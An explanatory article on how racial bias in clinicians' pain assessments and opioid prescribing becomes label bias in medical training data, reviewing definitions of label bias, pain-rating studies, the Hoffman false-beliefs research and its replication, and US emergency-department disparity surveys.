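# Racial bias in clinicians' judgements and the biased labels it leaves in medical data

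## How a clinician's judgement becomes a training label

Developers train a medical AI model on many patient records, each with a label, such as a diagnosis, a severity grade or a drug, which the model learns to predict for new patients. Many of these labels come from clinicians at work, and mostly American research has found that clinicians' judgements can differ with a patient's race when the clinical facts are the same. Where that happens, the difference passes into the label, the model and the test that developers use to check the model.

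A patient with a fractured forearm might arrive at an emergency department and rate the pain 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The nurse thinks the patient looks too calm for an 8 and enters an estimate of 5. The doctor reads the 5 and prescribes paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States). When the hospital later releases its records for research, the row for this visit has an 8 in one column, a 5 in another and paracetamol in a third. Each entry accurately records what someone said or did, but the entries conflict as descriptions of the same injury.

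The three entries about the patient's pain conflict a lot. *The Effect of Pain on the Relationship Between Triage Acuity and Emergency Department Hospitalization Rate and Length of Stay*, which analyses US emergency visits from 2010 to 2021, counts scores of 1 to 3 as mild pain, 4 to 6 as moderate and 7 to 10 as severe. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends paracetamol alone for an adult with a suspected arm fracture only if the pain is mild. It recommends adding codeine for moderate pain, and giving intravenous paracetamol with morphine for severe pain. (Codeine and morphine are both opioids, a family of addictive painkillers, and morphine is the stronger of the two.) On those two scales, the patient's pain is severe by the first entry, moderate by the second and mild by the third.

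Physicians and patients often rate the same pain differently. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* compared their ratings for 77 emergency patients in Saudi Arabia. The physicians scored the pain lower than the patient did in 70.1% of cases and higher in 16.9%. They rated the pain as severe in 26.0% of patients, while 48.1% of patients rated their own pain as severe.

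### The labels in a clinical record

Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe a real database of this type, *MIMIC-IV-ED*, which covers about 425,000 emergency stays at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. It includes each patient's race, and they warn that it may contain implicit biases from the way local staff collected the data. A developer could draw five kinds of label from such records.

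The first is a rating. *The triage table*, a page of MIMIC's documentation, defines the pain score as the patient's own, from 0 to 10. The table has no column for the nurse's opinion. If the nurse in the example had typed the 5 there, the 8 would have been lost and anyone using the data would take the 5 for the patient's answer.

At the same moment, staff grade each patient's severity from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) on the Emergency Severity Index. Researchers already use this grade as an outcome. For example, *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) examined how it varied with self-reported race, gender and age at one US medical centre.

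Trained coders assign up to nine diagnosis codes per stay, for billing, after the patient has left. An X-ray supports the code for a fracture, but many other codes are based only on a clinician's opinion. *Bias in medical AI* points out that a diagnosis used as a training target reflects one provider's subjective decision.

A test result exists only if somebody ordered the test, so even results that look objective can depend on a clinician's judgement. Some results come straight from a device, while others, such as X-ray reports, are a specialist's reading.

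The remaining option is to use treatment decisions. The Boston database lists drugs dispensed from an automated cabinet, but some drugs never pass through the cabinet, so a missing entry does not prove that the patient went untreated. A prescription also depends on more than the doctor's view of the pain. NICE advises caution with intravenous opioids in frail or older adults, so a doctor might give paracetamol alone because the pain seemed mild or because the patient was frail.

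Suppose a developer wants a model that identifies patients who need strong pain relief. If the label is the patient's own pain score, the patient with the broken arm is a positive example. If the label is the nurse's lower score or the prescription for paracetamol, the same case teaches the model that such patients don't need strong pain relief. The developer will usually test the model against the same label, so a model that recommends paracetamol for the next such patient counts as correct. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes predicting clinicians' decisions as a common approach in the field, and objects that it limits models to the current level of clinical performance.

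### Error, noise and bias in labels

The true state is the patient's actual condition, here severe pain, which may never be observed directly. The label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict or that developers score it against. People often treat the label as the true state and call it ground truth. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, write that machine-learning researchers in health, themselves included, have sometimes assumed that labels are "real". A proxy label is something easy to record that is used in place of the true state, such as a prescription for pain medication in place of pain, or a patient's healthcare costs in place of their need for care. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, add that labels reflect whatever produced them, whether testing,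 coding or administrative rules.

Choosing a column is therefore a claim about what it measures, even if the developer never states it. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call the choice a "de facto measurement model". Ordinary validation cannot test this claim, because held-out records contain the label but not the true state. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work on child-welfare screening, in which one imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and considers what would still be worrying about it. A model that perfectly predicted the doctor's prescriptions would still recommend paracetamol for the patient with the broken arm.

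Label noise is label error of any kind, including error that falls equally on everyone. Label bias is the part that differs between groups of patients who have the same true state. Write *Y* for the true state, *L* for the label and *A* for the patient's group. There is label bias when, for some values of *L* and *Y* and some pair of groups *a* and *b*,

P(*L* | *Y*, *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*L* | *Y*, *A* = *b*).

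In a hypothetical example, a hospital sees 200 Black and 200 white patients with fractures, and 100 in each group are in severe pain. Nurses record severe pain for 60 of those Black patients, 80 of those white patients and no one else. Their sensitivity, the share of true cases they identify, is 60% for Black patients and 80% for white patients, and this difference is label bias. If they had identified 70 in each group, the records would contain the same number of errors but no bias.

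In the biased hospital, 30% of Black patients and 40% of white patients are labelled as having severe pain, although the true figure is 50% for both. An analyst with only these labels cannot tell this hospital from one where the nurses are always right and Black patients have severe pain less often.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, use a one-sided version of the formula. Their *f* is the probability that a true positive in the disadvantaged group is labelled negative, which is 0.4 for Black patients in the invented hospital. They create the error by flipping labels in that group's training data, so they can still score their models against the original labels. A hospital has only the recorded labels, which contain errors for both groups, and the bias is the gap between the groups' error rates, 0.4 and 0.2.

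*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines label bias by what causes the label. In the simplest case the true state produces the label, as pain produces a pain score. The label *L* is unbiased if, once you know the true state *Y*, knowing the patient's group *A* doesn't help you predict *L* (*L* ⊥ *A* | *Y*). It is biased if the group also affects the label by some other path, such as a nurse's doubts about certain patients. For labels of this kind, the causal definition and the formula above agree.

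A correctly recorded label can still be biased when it comes before the true state and helps to cause it. Suppose a hospital records every dose of painkiller correctly, and a developer uses the dose as a stand-in for how much pain the patient has that night. The condition for an unbiased label is then reversed to *Y* ⊥ *A* | *L*, which means that among patients given the same dose (*L*), pain that night (*Y*) does not depend on group (*A*). If patients in one group more often go straight back to manual work, pain will depend on group even at the same dose, and the dose is a biased label.

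Mhasawade and colleagues also give a statistical criterion, which is whether equal scores from the best possible model of the label mean equal true risk in every group. Suppose such a model predicts the nurses' entries in the invented hospital, with race among its inputs, and that within each group the nurses miss the same share of cases whatever the injury. A score of 0.40 means that nurses will record severe pain for 40 in 100 such patients. Among white patients, 50 in 100 are then truly in severe pain (0.40 / 0.80), and among Black patients, 67 in 100 (0.40 / 0.60). A rule that gives morphine above 0.40 therefore requires Black patients to have a higher true risk of severe pain than white patients, and no check against the nurses' entries will reveal this. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that the causal condition does not guarantee this failure without further assumptions. Their way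 of exposing a biased label also needs at least one unbiased label for comparison.

### Disparity, clinician bias and label bias

A racial gap in medical records raises three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the groups received different care or had different outcomes, which is a disparity whatever its cause. The second is whether the patient's race changed the clinician's judgement or treatment when the clinical facts were the same, which is clinician bias. The third is whether the recorded label is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. The answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the other two are no.

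Disparity can occur alone. A city has two hospitals, and one has stopped giving opioids for arm fractures to anybody. More Black patients live near that one, so across the city Black patients with broken arms receive opioids less often. No doctor treats two patients differently because of race, and every pain score in the records is correct. (A developer who used the opioid column as a proxy for pain would still end up with label bias, because whether a label is biased depends on the true state it stands for.)

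Suppose a hospital's doctors want to see a worse fracture before they give a Black patient an opioid, but Black patients there happen to arrive with worse fractures, and the two effects cancel. Opioid rates are equal and the pain scores are again correct, so an analyst who looked only for a gap in rates would miss the doctors' bias. Detecting it requires comparing patients of different races with the same clinical case. Ghassemi and Nsoesie cite a 1999 study by Schulman and colleagues that did this. In that study, doctors were much less likely to recommend cardiac catheterisation, a procedure that examines the heart through a thin tube, for Black patients whose files were statistically identical to those of white patients.

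Label bias can occur without clinician bias or disparity in care when the label doesn't depend on a clinician's judgement, as with readings from a pulse oximeter, a fingertip device that estimates blood oxygen from light passed through the skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) tested five models of the device on 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units. All gave higher readings on darker skin. The differences were small, but they can mean substantially more missed cases of low oxygen. If a ward gave every patient the same amount of oxygen regardless of the reading, there would be no clinician bias or disparity in care, but the recorded blood oxygen levels would still be wrong more often for darker-skinned patients.

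Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, pooled 15 studies and found that low oxygen despite an acceptable reading was 1.67 times as common in Black as in white patients (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 1.90). That ratio is weaker evidence of label bias than the English result, because it also depends on how common low oxygen is in each group. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, a review of 116 articles, lists clinicians' implicit bias and biased equipment as separate sources of error.

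### What "race" means in these records

Race in this research is a social category. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the racial categories for federal data, describes them as a sociopolitical construct that is self-reported or observed and has no biological or genetic basis. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) also states that race has no genetic basis, but notes that scientists disagree about whether to use it in study design or medical decisions. Skin tone, which affects oximeter readings, is a physical property that correlates only roughly with race.

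Most studies rely on the race that patients report for themselves, but the race in a hospital record may not have come from the patient. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, cite research in which clerks filled it in from a patient's surname or appearance. In a survey at two New York clinics, 33% of respondents at one and 22% at the other identified themselves differently from how the clinic's database recorded them. Among patients admitted to two different hospitals, the recorded race usually matched for Black and white patients, but much less often for everyone else.

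If such errors are random, they mix the groups together and make real gaps between them look smaller. Research on clinician bias has a subtler problem, because the race that matters there is the one the clinician perceived, and self-reported race only approximates it.

The evidence also comes mostly from the United States. Of the 15 oximeter studies that Parr and colleagues pooled, 13 are from the United States, one is from Britain and one is from an international registry. Gaps measured in American hospitals, with American insurance and prescribing habits, may differ in size elsewhere.

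### Why pain is the hardest case

An arterial blood sample can show that an oximeter was wrong, and a second radiologist can recheck an X-ray, but there is no equivalent check for pain. Epic's *Black Patients Are Administered Opioid Pain Medications Less Often*, an analysis by the American records-software company, notes that pulse and blood pressure do not reliably track the pain that patients report, and that the decision to give an opioid typically depends on the clinician's assessment. The nurse who changed an 8 to a 5 had nothing to check either number against, so the entry depended on whether the nurse believed the patient. Ghassemi and Nsoesie cite research on the language of clinical notes, which suggests that clinicians may find Black patients less credible.

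The patient's own score is the best available label for pain, but it is not the true state. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, people described lowering their scores because they thought they tolerated pain better than others, or because the pain had eased by the time they reached a doctor. One under-reported because they thought the doctor knew better or would not believe the real number. If patients of one race expect disbelief more often and round down because of it, self-reported pain is also a biased label, and the gap between the nurse's score and the patient's understates the nurse's error. Rounding up for the same reason would have the opposite effect. The true pain, *Y* in the formula, is missing for every patient, so researchers have to compare one label with another, usually the clinician's estimate with the patient's own.

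## How clinicians estimate a patient's pain

Clinicians usually hear a patient's own pain rating before they estimate the pain themselves. They then adjust that rating based on other evidence, such as the injury, the patient's face and manner, memories of similar cases, and their view of whether the patient exaggerates.

Some of the adjustment clinicians make to patients' pain scores is unrelated to race. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department*, a study of videotaped patients, found only moderate agreement between patients' scores and physicians' scores. The physicians gave younger patients lower scores, and senior physicians tended to give higher scores than junior ones. A common explanation for such gaps is that clinicians rely on their experience of a condition. If they think cellulitis (a skin infection) isn't very painful, they give a patient who has it a low score, whatever number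 the patient gave.

A patient's race can affect how far a clinician believes their report of pain. *Cultural Framing and the Impact On Acute Pain and Pain Services*, a review, describes a general tendency for people to think that they report their own pain accurately while others overstate theirs. It cites research in which physicians' suspicion of exaggeration varied with the patient's ethnic background, and the patients they suspected later got less pain relief. It also describes a simulated consultation in which Black patients reported less pain, and showed fewer physical signs of it, when the "physician" was also Black.

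Some clinicians also believe that Black patients bear pain better. *Does ethnicity affect pain management for people with advanced disease?* reviews interviews in which Black and white doctors expressed this view. One Black American physician thought that Black patients "can cope because of struggle". A white colleague thought they put up with pain for longer before seeing a doctor, which, if true, would be a reason to take their pain more seriously once they arrive. Other doctors in the same study thought that age and money mattered more.

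Reading the patient's face is another source of error. In laboratory experiments, white participants have tended to need a more intense expression before they see pain in a Black face than in a white one. This would lower a pain estimate before any conscious belief about the patient affected it. But the participants are mostly lay people looking at pictures, without the medical history and X-ray that a clinician would have.

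### Comparing the patient's score with the physician's

The most direct evidence comes from asking patients and their own physicians to rate the same pain. Staton, Panda and colleagues (2007), in *When race matters*, did this with 463 patients who had chronic non-cancer pain, at 12 primary care centres. On a scale from 0 to 10, physicians rated the pain at least two points lower than the patient did in 39% of cases and at least two points higher in 15%. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, cite the same study as finding that physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of the others.

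Staton and colleagues found that physicians underestimated pain in 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients, which makes underestimation 1.4 times as common in Black patients. Their conclusion that physicians are twice as likely to underestimate Black patients' pain overstates this result. It is based on an odds ratio of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.81), which compares the odds of underestimation (cases with it divided by cases without it) in the two groups. When an outcome is this common, an odds ratio is a good deal larger than the ratio of the percentages.

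A gap like this could also arise if physicians paid no attention to race, because their scores often vary less than patients' scores do. In the Saudi emergency department described in the previous section, *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* found that patients' ratings averaged 7.0 (standard deviation 3.1) and physicians' averaged 6.3 (standard deviation 2.0). In the extreme case, a doctor who wrote 6 for every patient would underestimate everyone who reported an 8, 9 or 10 by two points or more. Hoffman and colleagues note that Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients. If 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of the others reported 8 or above, this doctor would reproduce Staton's percentages exactly.

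More Black patients would get an entry that is too low, but the doctor's entries would not show label bias as the previous section defined it, because patients in equal pain get equal entries. To find label bias, researchers would have to compare Black and white patients who gave the same score, which the two percentages do not do.

Uniformly cautious scoring may not fully explain the racial gap in pain estimates, however. *Racialized disparities in pain and pain care among Belgian youth* (Kissi, Carey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of chronic back pain in which Black patients reported more pain and worse disability than white patients, yet providers tended to underestimate their pain. Black patients also got fewer scans, even after the researchers adjusted for income, insurance, education and pain severity. Avoiding the ends of the pain scale would not by itself explain the difference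 in scans.

*Minority cancer patients and their providers* (Anderson, Mendoza and colleagues, 2000) is often cited alongside Staton's research, but it cannot show a difference between Black and white patients because it had no white comparison group. It studied 108 poor African-American and Hispanic patients whose cancer had spread or come back. Physicians underestimated the severity of pain for 74% of the African-American patients and 64% of the Hispanic ones. The Saudi physicians also underestimated most patients' pain, with no Black-white contrast involved. In Anderson's study, physicians were more likely to underestimate women's pain than men's. In a companion survey of 55 physicians and nurses, the barriers to good pain control included poor assessment, patients' reluctance to report pain and a lack of staff time.

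Todd, Lee and Hoffman (1994), in *The Effect of Ethnicity on Physician Estimates of Pain Severity*, found no statistically significant difference in how far physicians underestimated the pain of Hispanic and non-Hispanic white patients. They studied 138 white and 69 Hispanic patients with injured arms or legs at a Los Angeles emergency department. Patients and physicians rated the pain by marking a line, measured in millimetres. The two groups of patients rated their pain almost equally (39.8 mm for white patients and 39.0 mm for Hispanic patients), so differences in reported pain are unlikely to have skewed the comparison. Physicians' estimates were below the patients' ratings by 6.1 mm for white patients and 9.4 mm for Hispanic patients (P = 0.38), and adjusting for other differences between the groups did not change the result.

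Todd and colleagues conclude that physicians assess pain equally well in both groups, and that researchers should look elsewhere for the cause of unequal prescribing. But their data rule out only a very large gap in assessment, not a modest one. Assuming a conventional test, the P value implies that the extra underestimation of Hispanic patients' pain could be anywhere from about −4 mm to about 11 mm. The study also had no Black patients, so it does not contradict Staton.

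### False beliefs about Black people's bodies

Studies of real consultations cannot easily show why a physician's estimate of pain is low, but experiments can hold the clinical facts constant and change only the patient's race. In *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found in four experiments that Americans, including nurses, nursing students and Black participants, assume that Black people feel less pain than white people. Two further experiments suggested that people assume this because they think Black Americans have lower social status and so harder lives. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2016) weakened this explanation in a *Correction*, which reported that the effect of status on pain ratings in the last experiment was no longer significant once they put back the participants they had excluded.

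Measures of racial prejudice had mostly failed to predict who underestimates Black people's pain, so Hoffman and colleagues tested whether beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people could explain it. Participants rated 15 statements about such differences from "definitely untrue" to "definitely true". Eleven were false, including that Black people's skin is thicker than white people's and that their nerve endings are less sensitive.

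Study 1 recruited lay people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The analysis covered the 92 who were white, born in the United States and native speakers of English. Each participant rated how much 18 mishaps, such as slamming a hand in a car door, would hurt on a scale from 1 (not painful) to 4 (extremely painful). They rated the pain first for themselves and then for either a Black or a white person of their own gender, chosen at random.

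The statistical model, leaving out its controls for age, gender and self-ratings, had the form

rating = *a* + *b*·*R* + *c*·*F* + *d*·(*R* × *F*),

where *R* is the race of the person in the scenarios and *F* is the participant's score for false beliefs, in standard deviations from the average. The effect of race for a given participant is *b* + *d*·*F*. If *d* is zero, beliefs make no difference to it. Hoffman and colleagues estimated both *b* and *d* at −0.07, with P = 0.021 for *b* and P = 0.040 for *d*. Participants one standard deviation above the average in false beliefs therefore rated the Black person's pain lower (−0.07 − 0.07 = −0.14), and for those one standard deviation below, the two terms cancelled out.

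Study 2 included 418 medical students and residents (junior doctors in specialist training). The main analysis used the 222 who were white and met the same language and nationality criteria, of whom only 28 were residents. Each participant read two medical cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient. Names such as Darnell or Connor and a line in the notes indicated race, and the researchers varied which patient had which condition. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10, wrote which painkiller they would recommend, and then answered the questions about biology.

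About half of the 222 participants rated at least one false statement "possibly true" or higher, and on average they endorsed between one and two of the 11. Among first-year students, 40% thought it at least possible that Black people's skin is thicker, compared with 25% of residents. For the claim that Black people's blood clots faster, the figures were 29% of first-years and 4% of residents.

Hoffman and colleagues showed both cases to ten experienced physicians to decide which treatments were accurate. Nine would have given an opioid for the fracture and eight for the kidney stone, so the researchers counted any answer that included an opioid as accurate and any that relied on paracetamol, anti-inflammatory drugs or an ice pack as inaccurate. This standard is itself an expert label, and under it, caution about opioids counts as a mistake.

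The effect of the patient's race again depended on participants' false beliefs, both for pain ratings (P = 0.002) and for the accuracy of treatment (P = 0.018). The table shows the gaps between the two patients for participants one standard deviation above and below the average in false beliefs. A positive number means a higher pain rating, or more accurate treatment, for the white patient.

| Participants | Gap in pain rating (0 to 10 scale) | Gap in accurate treatment |
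|---|---|---|
| More false beliefs | +0.45 (P = 0.026) | +15 percentage points (P = 0.014) |
| Fewer false beliefs | −0.48 (P = 0.020) | −6 percentage points (not significant) |

Half a point is small compared with the two-point difference that Staton and colleagues required to count a disagreement. The 15-percentage-point treatment gap matters more in practice, because it could affect whether many patients get an opioid, but it is the less certain result. Hoffman and colleagues preferred a linear model. In the logistic and probit models that researchers often use for yes-or-no outcomes, the interaction just missed the usual significance threshold (P = 0.061 and P = 0.054).

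Study 2 found no significant overall effect of the patient's race on white medical trainees' pain ratings, although people often cite it as proof that these trainees underestimate Black patients' pain. Participants with more false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's, but those with fewer rated it higher by about as much. Hoffman and colleagues had not expected the higher ratings. They suggest that the participants who gave them may have known that Black patients report more pain on average, or may have been compensating for disparities they had heard about. The second explanation is plausible because every participant saw both a Black and a white patient, and so could guess what the study was about.

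Unexpectedly, the gap came mainly from ratings of the white patient, which were higher among participants with more false beliefs. Ratings of the Black patient hardly varied with false beliefs, though in Study 1 both ratings had. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt extra sympathy for patients of their own race or believed that white people are frail. Because nobody in the written cases was really in pain, the cases cannot show whether participants with more false beliefs rated the white patient's pain too high or those with fewer rated it too low.

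Study 2 does not establish that the beliefs caused the ratings either. Participants came with their own beliefs, so those with more false beliefs may have differed in other ways. Participants who rated the white patient's pain higher than the Black patient's also tended to treat the white patient more accurately (the two gaps correlated at 0.46). This is consistent with false beliefs affecting pain estimates, and those estimates affecting treatment, but does not prove it.

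The results for non-white participants make it harder to accept that false beliefs about race bias pain ratings and treatment choices. *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a working paper on the same data, compares 111 non-white students and residents with the 222 white ones. The non-white participants endorsed the false statements about as often, and 12% of them thought Black people's nerve endings might be less sensitive, compared with 7% of white participants. But their beliefs predicted neither their pain ratings nor their treatment choices. The association between beliefs and judgements differed significantly between the groups (P = 0.015 for pain and P = 0.027 for treatment), so the smaller non-white sample doesn't fully explain this result. Trawalter and colleagues propose that non-white trainees either do not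 use these beliefs or correct for them. Some further factor must contribute to the link among white participants, or else part of that link is chance.

Non-white participants also chose the "accurate" treatment less often on average. Trawalter and colleagues suggest that this may reflect greater caution about opioids among minorities. Such caution lowers accuracy scores under the panel's standard.

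### The failed replication

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 experiments from the journal that published Hoffman's paper. They considered only experiments run on Mechanical Turk, and they list an original sample of 92 people for Hoffman. They therefore repeated Study 1, because Study 2 recruited through medical schools and analysed 222 participants.

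The replication, with 503 participants, found no significant effect in the original direction. Holzmeister and colleagues set their sample sizes to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original, so they would probably have detected the effect if the original estimate was about right. Before the replications, 162 social scientists traded on which findings would hold up, and their prices put Hoffman's among the 12 least likely to replicate. Four of those 12 replicated, compared with 14 of all 26.

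The replication is weaker evidence against the original than the word "failed" might suggest. The two estimates did not differ significantly (P = 0.086), largely because an estimate from 92 people is imprecise. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result per paper, and they warn that the outcome may not apply to a paper's other results. The pool of people on Mechanical Turk may also have changed between the two studies.

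Nobody appears to have repeated Study 2. FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists only Holzmeister and colleagues' replication of Study 1. The failure to replicate Study 1 does not refute Study 2, which had more participants, stronger statistical evidence for the pain ratings, and a task closer to clinical work. But Study 2 tested the same idea with the same questionnaire, and the larger of the two tests on lay people found little support for it. The link between false beliefs and medical trainees' estimates is best treated as unconfirmed. The survey result, that many trainees in 2016 thought such statements might be true, does not depend on this link, and neither does Staton's comparison of physicians with their own patients, which involved no questions about biology.

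### Germany and Belgium

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and stereotypes elsewhere can take a different form. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* (Pérez Rosal, Faber and Williams, 2025) describes a mock diagnosis that some German healthcare staff use for patients they think are exaggerating their pain. The name means "Mediterranean disease". Staff apply it mostly to women from southern Europe or Turkey, but also to other patients they see as foreign. Variants include "Morbus Bosporus" and "Mamma-mia-Syndrome".

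The American stereotype is that Black people feel less pain, and the German stereotype is that Mediterranean patients exaggerate theirs. Either belief leads clinicians to record a lower pain score than the patient reported. Pérez Rosal and colleagues point out that patients can face both stereotypes, so that staff expect them to endure pain and disbelieve them when they complain.

In 2017, nurses at a Hamburg hospital misjudged a patient's reports of pain, and a colleague corrected them. They had repeatedly recorded a labouring woman's complaints of severe pain, but they told the anaesthetist that the woman, who was of Turkish heritage, was "likely another Morbus Mediterraneus case". The anaesthetist examined her, found that her vital signs and visible distress fitted severe pain, and gave her an epidural. In another case, a Berlin medical student saw a doctor do hardly any tests on a woman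 with abdominal pain who spoke little German, then discharge her with a mild painkiller. The doctor also used the phrase "Morbus Mediterraneus" for her.

In interviews that Pérez Rosal and colleagues cite, some medical students called the term "super racist" and others called it "very practical". A study of women giving birth does not support the stereotype, since it found that Turkish women were less likely than German women to ask for an epidural.

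This is evidence that the attitude exists in German hospitals, but it does not measure how often the attitude changes a pain estimate. Pérez Rosal and colleagues draw on interviews, anecdotes and history, and they acknowledge that German data on race and pain treatment are limited. German statistics usually record "migration background" instead of race, and this category does not closely match the people whom staff treat as foreign. A developer using German records could therefore have biased pain estimates and no column for detecting the bias.

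In a Belgian study, Kissi and colleagues tested 76 young people aged 8 to 17, about two-thirds of them white and the rest Black or Brown. Each kept a hand in water at 8°C for as long as they could bear it, up to a four-minute limit they weren't told about. White participants lasted 174 seconds on average and Black and Brown participants 92 seconds, the opposite of what the stereotype that Black and Brown people are tougher predicts. The two groups' reports of recent pain did not differ significantly after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

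Black and Brown participants also reported more racial discrimination when they sought care for pain, averaging 1.77 against 1.04 for white participants on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Both averages are close to "never". The sample was small and recruited partly through social media and word of mouth. Since no clinician rated anyone's pain, the study cannot show whether Belgian clinicians underestimate it.

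## Unequal treatment of acute pain

A painkiller prescription shows that a clinician judged a patient's pain to need a drug. Hospitals routinely record prescriptions, so researchers can use them to compare far more patients than they could by asking doctors to estimate pain. But clinicians also consider safety and possible misuse when choosing a drug, and a patient with no painkiller on record may have declined one or taken one before arriving.

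The label also depends on which drug column a developer picks. Singhal, Tien and Hsia (2016), in *Racial-Ethnic Disparities in Opioid Prescriptions at Emergency Department Visits*, separated opioids that staff gave in the department from those they prescribed to take home. On US visits for toothache between 2007 and 2011, 30% of adults got an opioid in the department and 57% got a prescription for one. For abdominal pain the figures were 44% and 25%. Racial gaps were about as wide for doses given in the department as for take-home prescriptions, though Singhal and colleagues had expected wider gaps in prescriptions, which require more trust in the patient.

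### Why researchers study fractures, appendicitis and kidney stones

Comparing the treatment of everyone who reports pain can mislead, because groups may come to emergency departments with different problems. Goyal, Kuppermann and colleagues point out in *Racial Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Appendicitis in Emergency Departments* (2015) that minority patients in the United States more often rely on the emergency department for ordinary care. If Black patients' stomach aches tend to have milder causes, giving them fewer opioids might be right.

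Researchers studying unequal pain treatment pick conditions that are painful for almost anyone and that a test can confirm, such as a broken arm or leg, a kidney stone or appendicitis. Singhal and colleagues call fractures and kidney stones "definitive" conditions, in contrast to back pain, abdominal pain and toothache, where a doctor often has only the patient's word. Fractures still vary in how much they hurt, so most studies also adjust for a pain score or for features of the injury.

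### Fractures in Los Angeles and Atlanta

*Ethnicity as a Risk Factor for Inadequate Emergency Department Analgesia* (Todd, Samaroo and Hoffman, 1993) is the best-known early study. It covered 139 adults and older teenagers with broken long bones at a Los Angeles hospital, 31 Hispanic and 108 non-Hispanic white. It excluded patients with doubtful fractures, injuries more than six hours old, confusion or signs of drinking. Hispanic patients were about twice as likely to receive no painkiller (relative risk 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.35 to 3.32). They were also less likely to speak English or have insurance, but adjusting for such differences did not remove the gap. The size of the gap after full adjustment is very uncertain, as the odds ratio could be anywhere from 2.2 to 25.

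In *Ethnicity and analgesic practice* (2000), Todd, Deaton and colleagues repeated the study with 127 Black and 90 white fracture patients in Atlanta. They removed ethnic identifiers from the records before a physician coded the injuries and a nurse coded the treatment, so the reviewers' expectations could not easily affect the result. In the emergency department, 57% of Black patients and 74% of white patients received a painkiller. None of the factors the researchers measured explained the difference.

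The medical notes contained similar records of pain complaints for both groups. These notes are weaker evidence of equal pain than scores from each patient would be, because they show only what staff wrote down. If staff recorded Black patients' complaints less fully, those patients were in more pain than the notes suggest, and the study understates the problem.

### The national survey

Most of the later evidence comes from one survey, the National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey, which samples visits to American emergency departments every year. *Trends in opioid prescribing by race/ethnicity for patients seeking care* (Pletcher, Kertesz and colleagues, 2008) covers 156,729 pain-related visits from 1993 to 2005. Patients received an opioid on 31% of visits by white people, 28% by Asian and other patients, 24% by Hispanic people and 23% by Black people. Adjusting for pain severity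 and other factors barely changed the gap between Black and white patients (odds ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.70).

The gap was wider among patients in worse pain. Among those in severe pain, 52% of white patients, 42% of Hispanic patients and 39% of Black patients received opioids, according to AHRQ's *Blacks, Hispanics, and other minority groups are less likely to get strong pain medications*, a summary by the US health-research agency that helped fund the study. Pletcher and colleagues also found differences among children and among patients with fractures or kidney stones.

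Goyal and colleagues analyzed appendicitis visits by patients aged 21 or under in the 2003 to 2010 surveys. Similar shares of Black and white patients received some painkiller (54.8% and 57.0%), but white patients received opioids about twice as often (43.1% compared with 20.7%). Black patients more often received only a weaker painkiller, such as ibuprofen (34.1% compared with 13.9%). Among patients in severe pain, the estimated opioid rates after adjustment for ethnicity were 24.5% for Black patients and 58.3% for white patients.

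Goyal and colleagues suggest that doctors recognised pain equally regardless of race but required a higher pain score before giving Black children opioids. The sample is small for so specific a conclusion. Black patients made up 8.8% of these visits, and the confidence interval for their opioid rate is 5.3% to 36.0%. The survey also recorded pain scores on arrival, while patients could receive the drugs at any time during the visit.

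For fractures, the survey's evidence is less consistent than Pletcher's paper suggests. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Analgesic Prescription*, Tamayo-Sarver, Hinze and colleagues (2003) found that Black patients in the 1997 to 1999 surveys were less likely to get opioids for migraine and back pain, but found no significant difference for fractures. In the 2007 to 2011 surveys, Singhal and colleagues found that Black patients had 0.58 times the odds of white patients of receiving an opioid in the emergency department for back pain and 0.50 times for abdominal pain, but found no detectable gap for fractures or kidney stones.

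Singhal's sample included only 594 fracture visits, and the odds ratio for Black patients was 0.83, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.64. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as Pletcher's, so the result does not prove that the gap disappears once a test confirms the injury.

Better evidence of equal treatment comes from *Race, ethnicity, and management of pain from long-bone fractures* (2008), which followed patients as they came in to two urban academic hospitals. Opioids went to 66% of Black, 69% of white and 74% of Hispanic patients. Dose, time to treatment and change in pain did not differ significantly either. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, the staff knew that researchers were watching how they used painkillers, though not that ethnicity was the subject. They may have treated everyone more carefully as a result.

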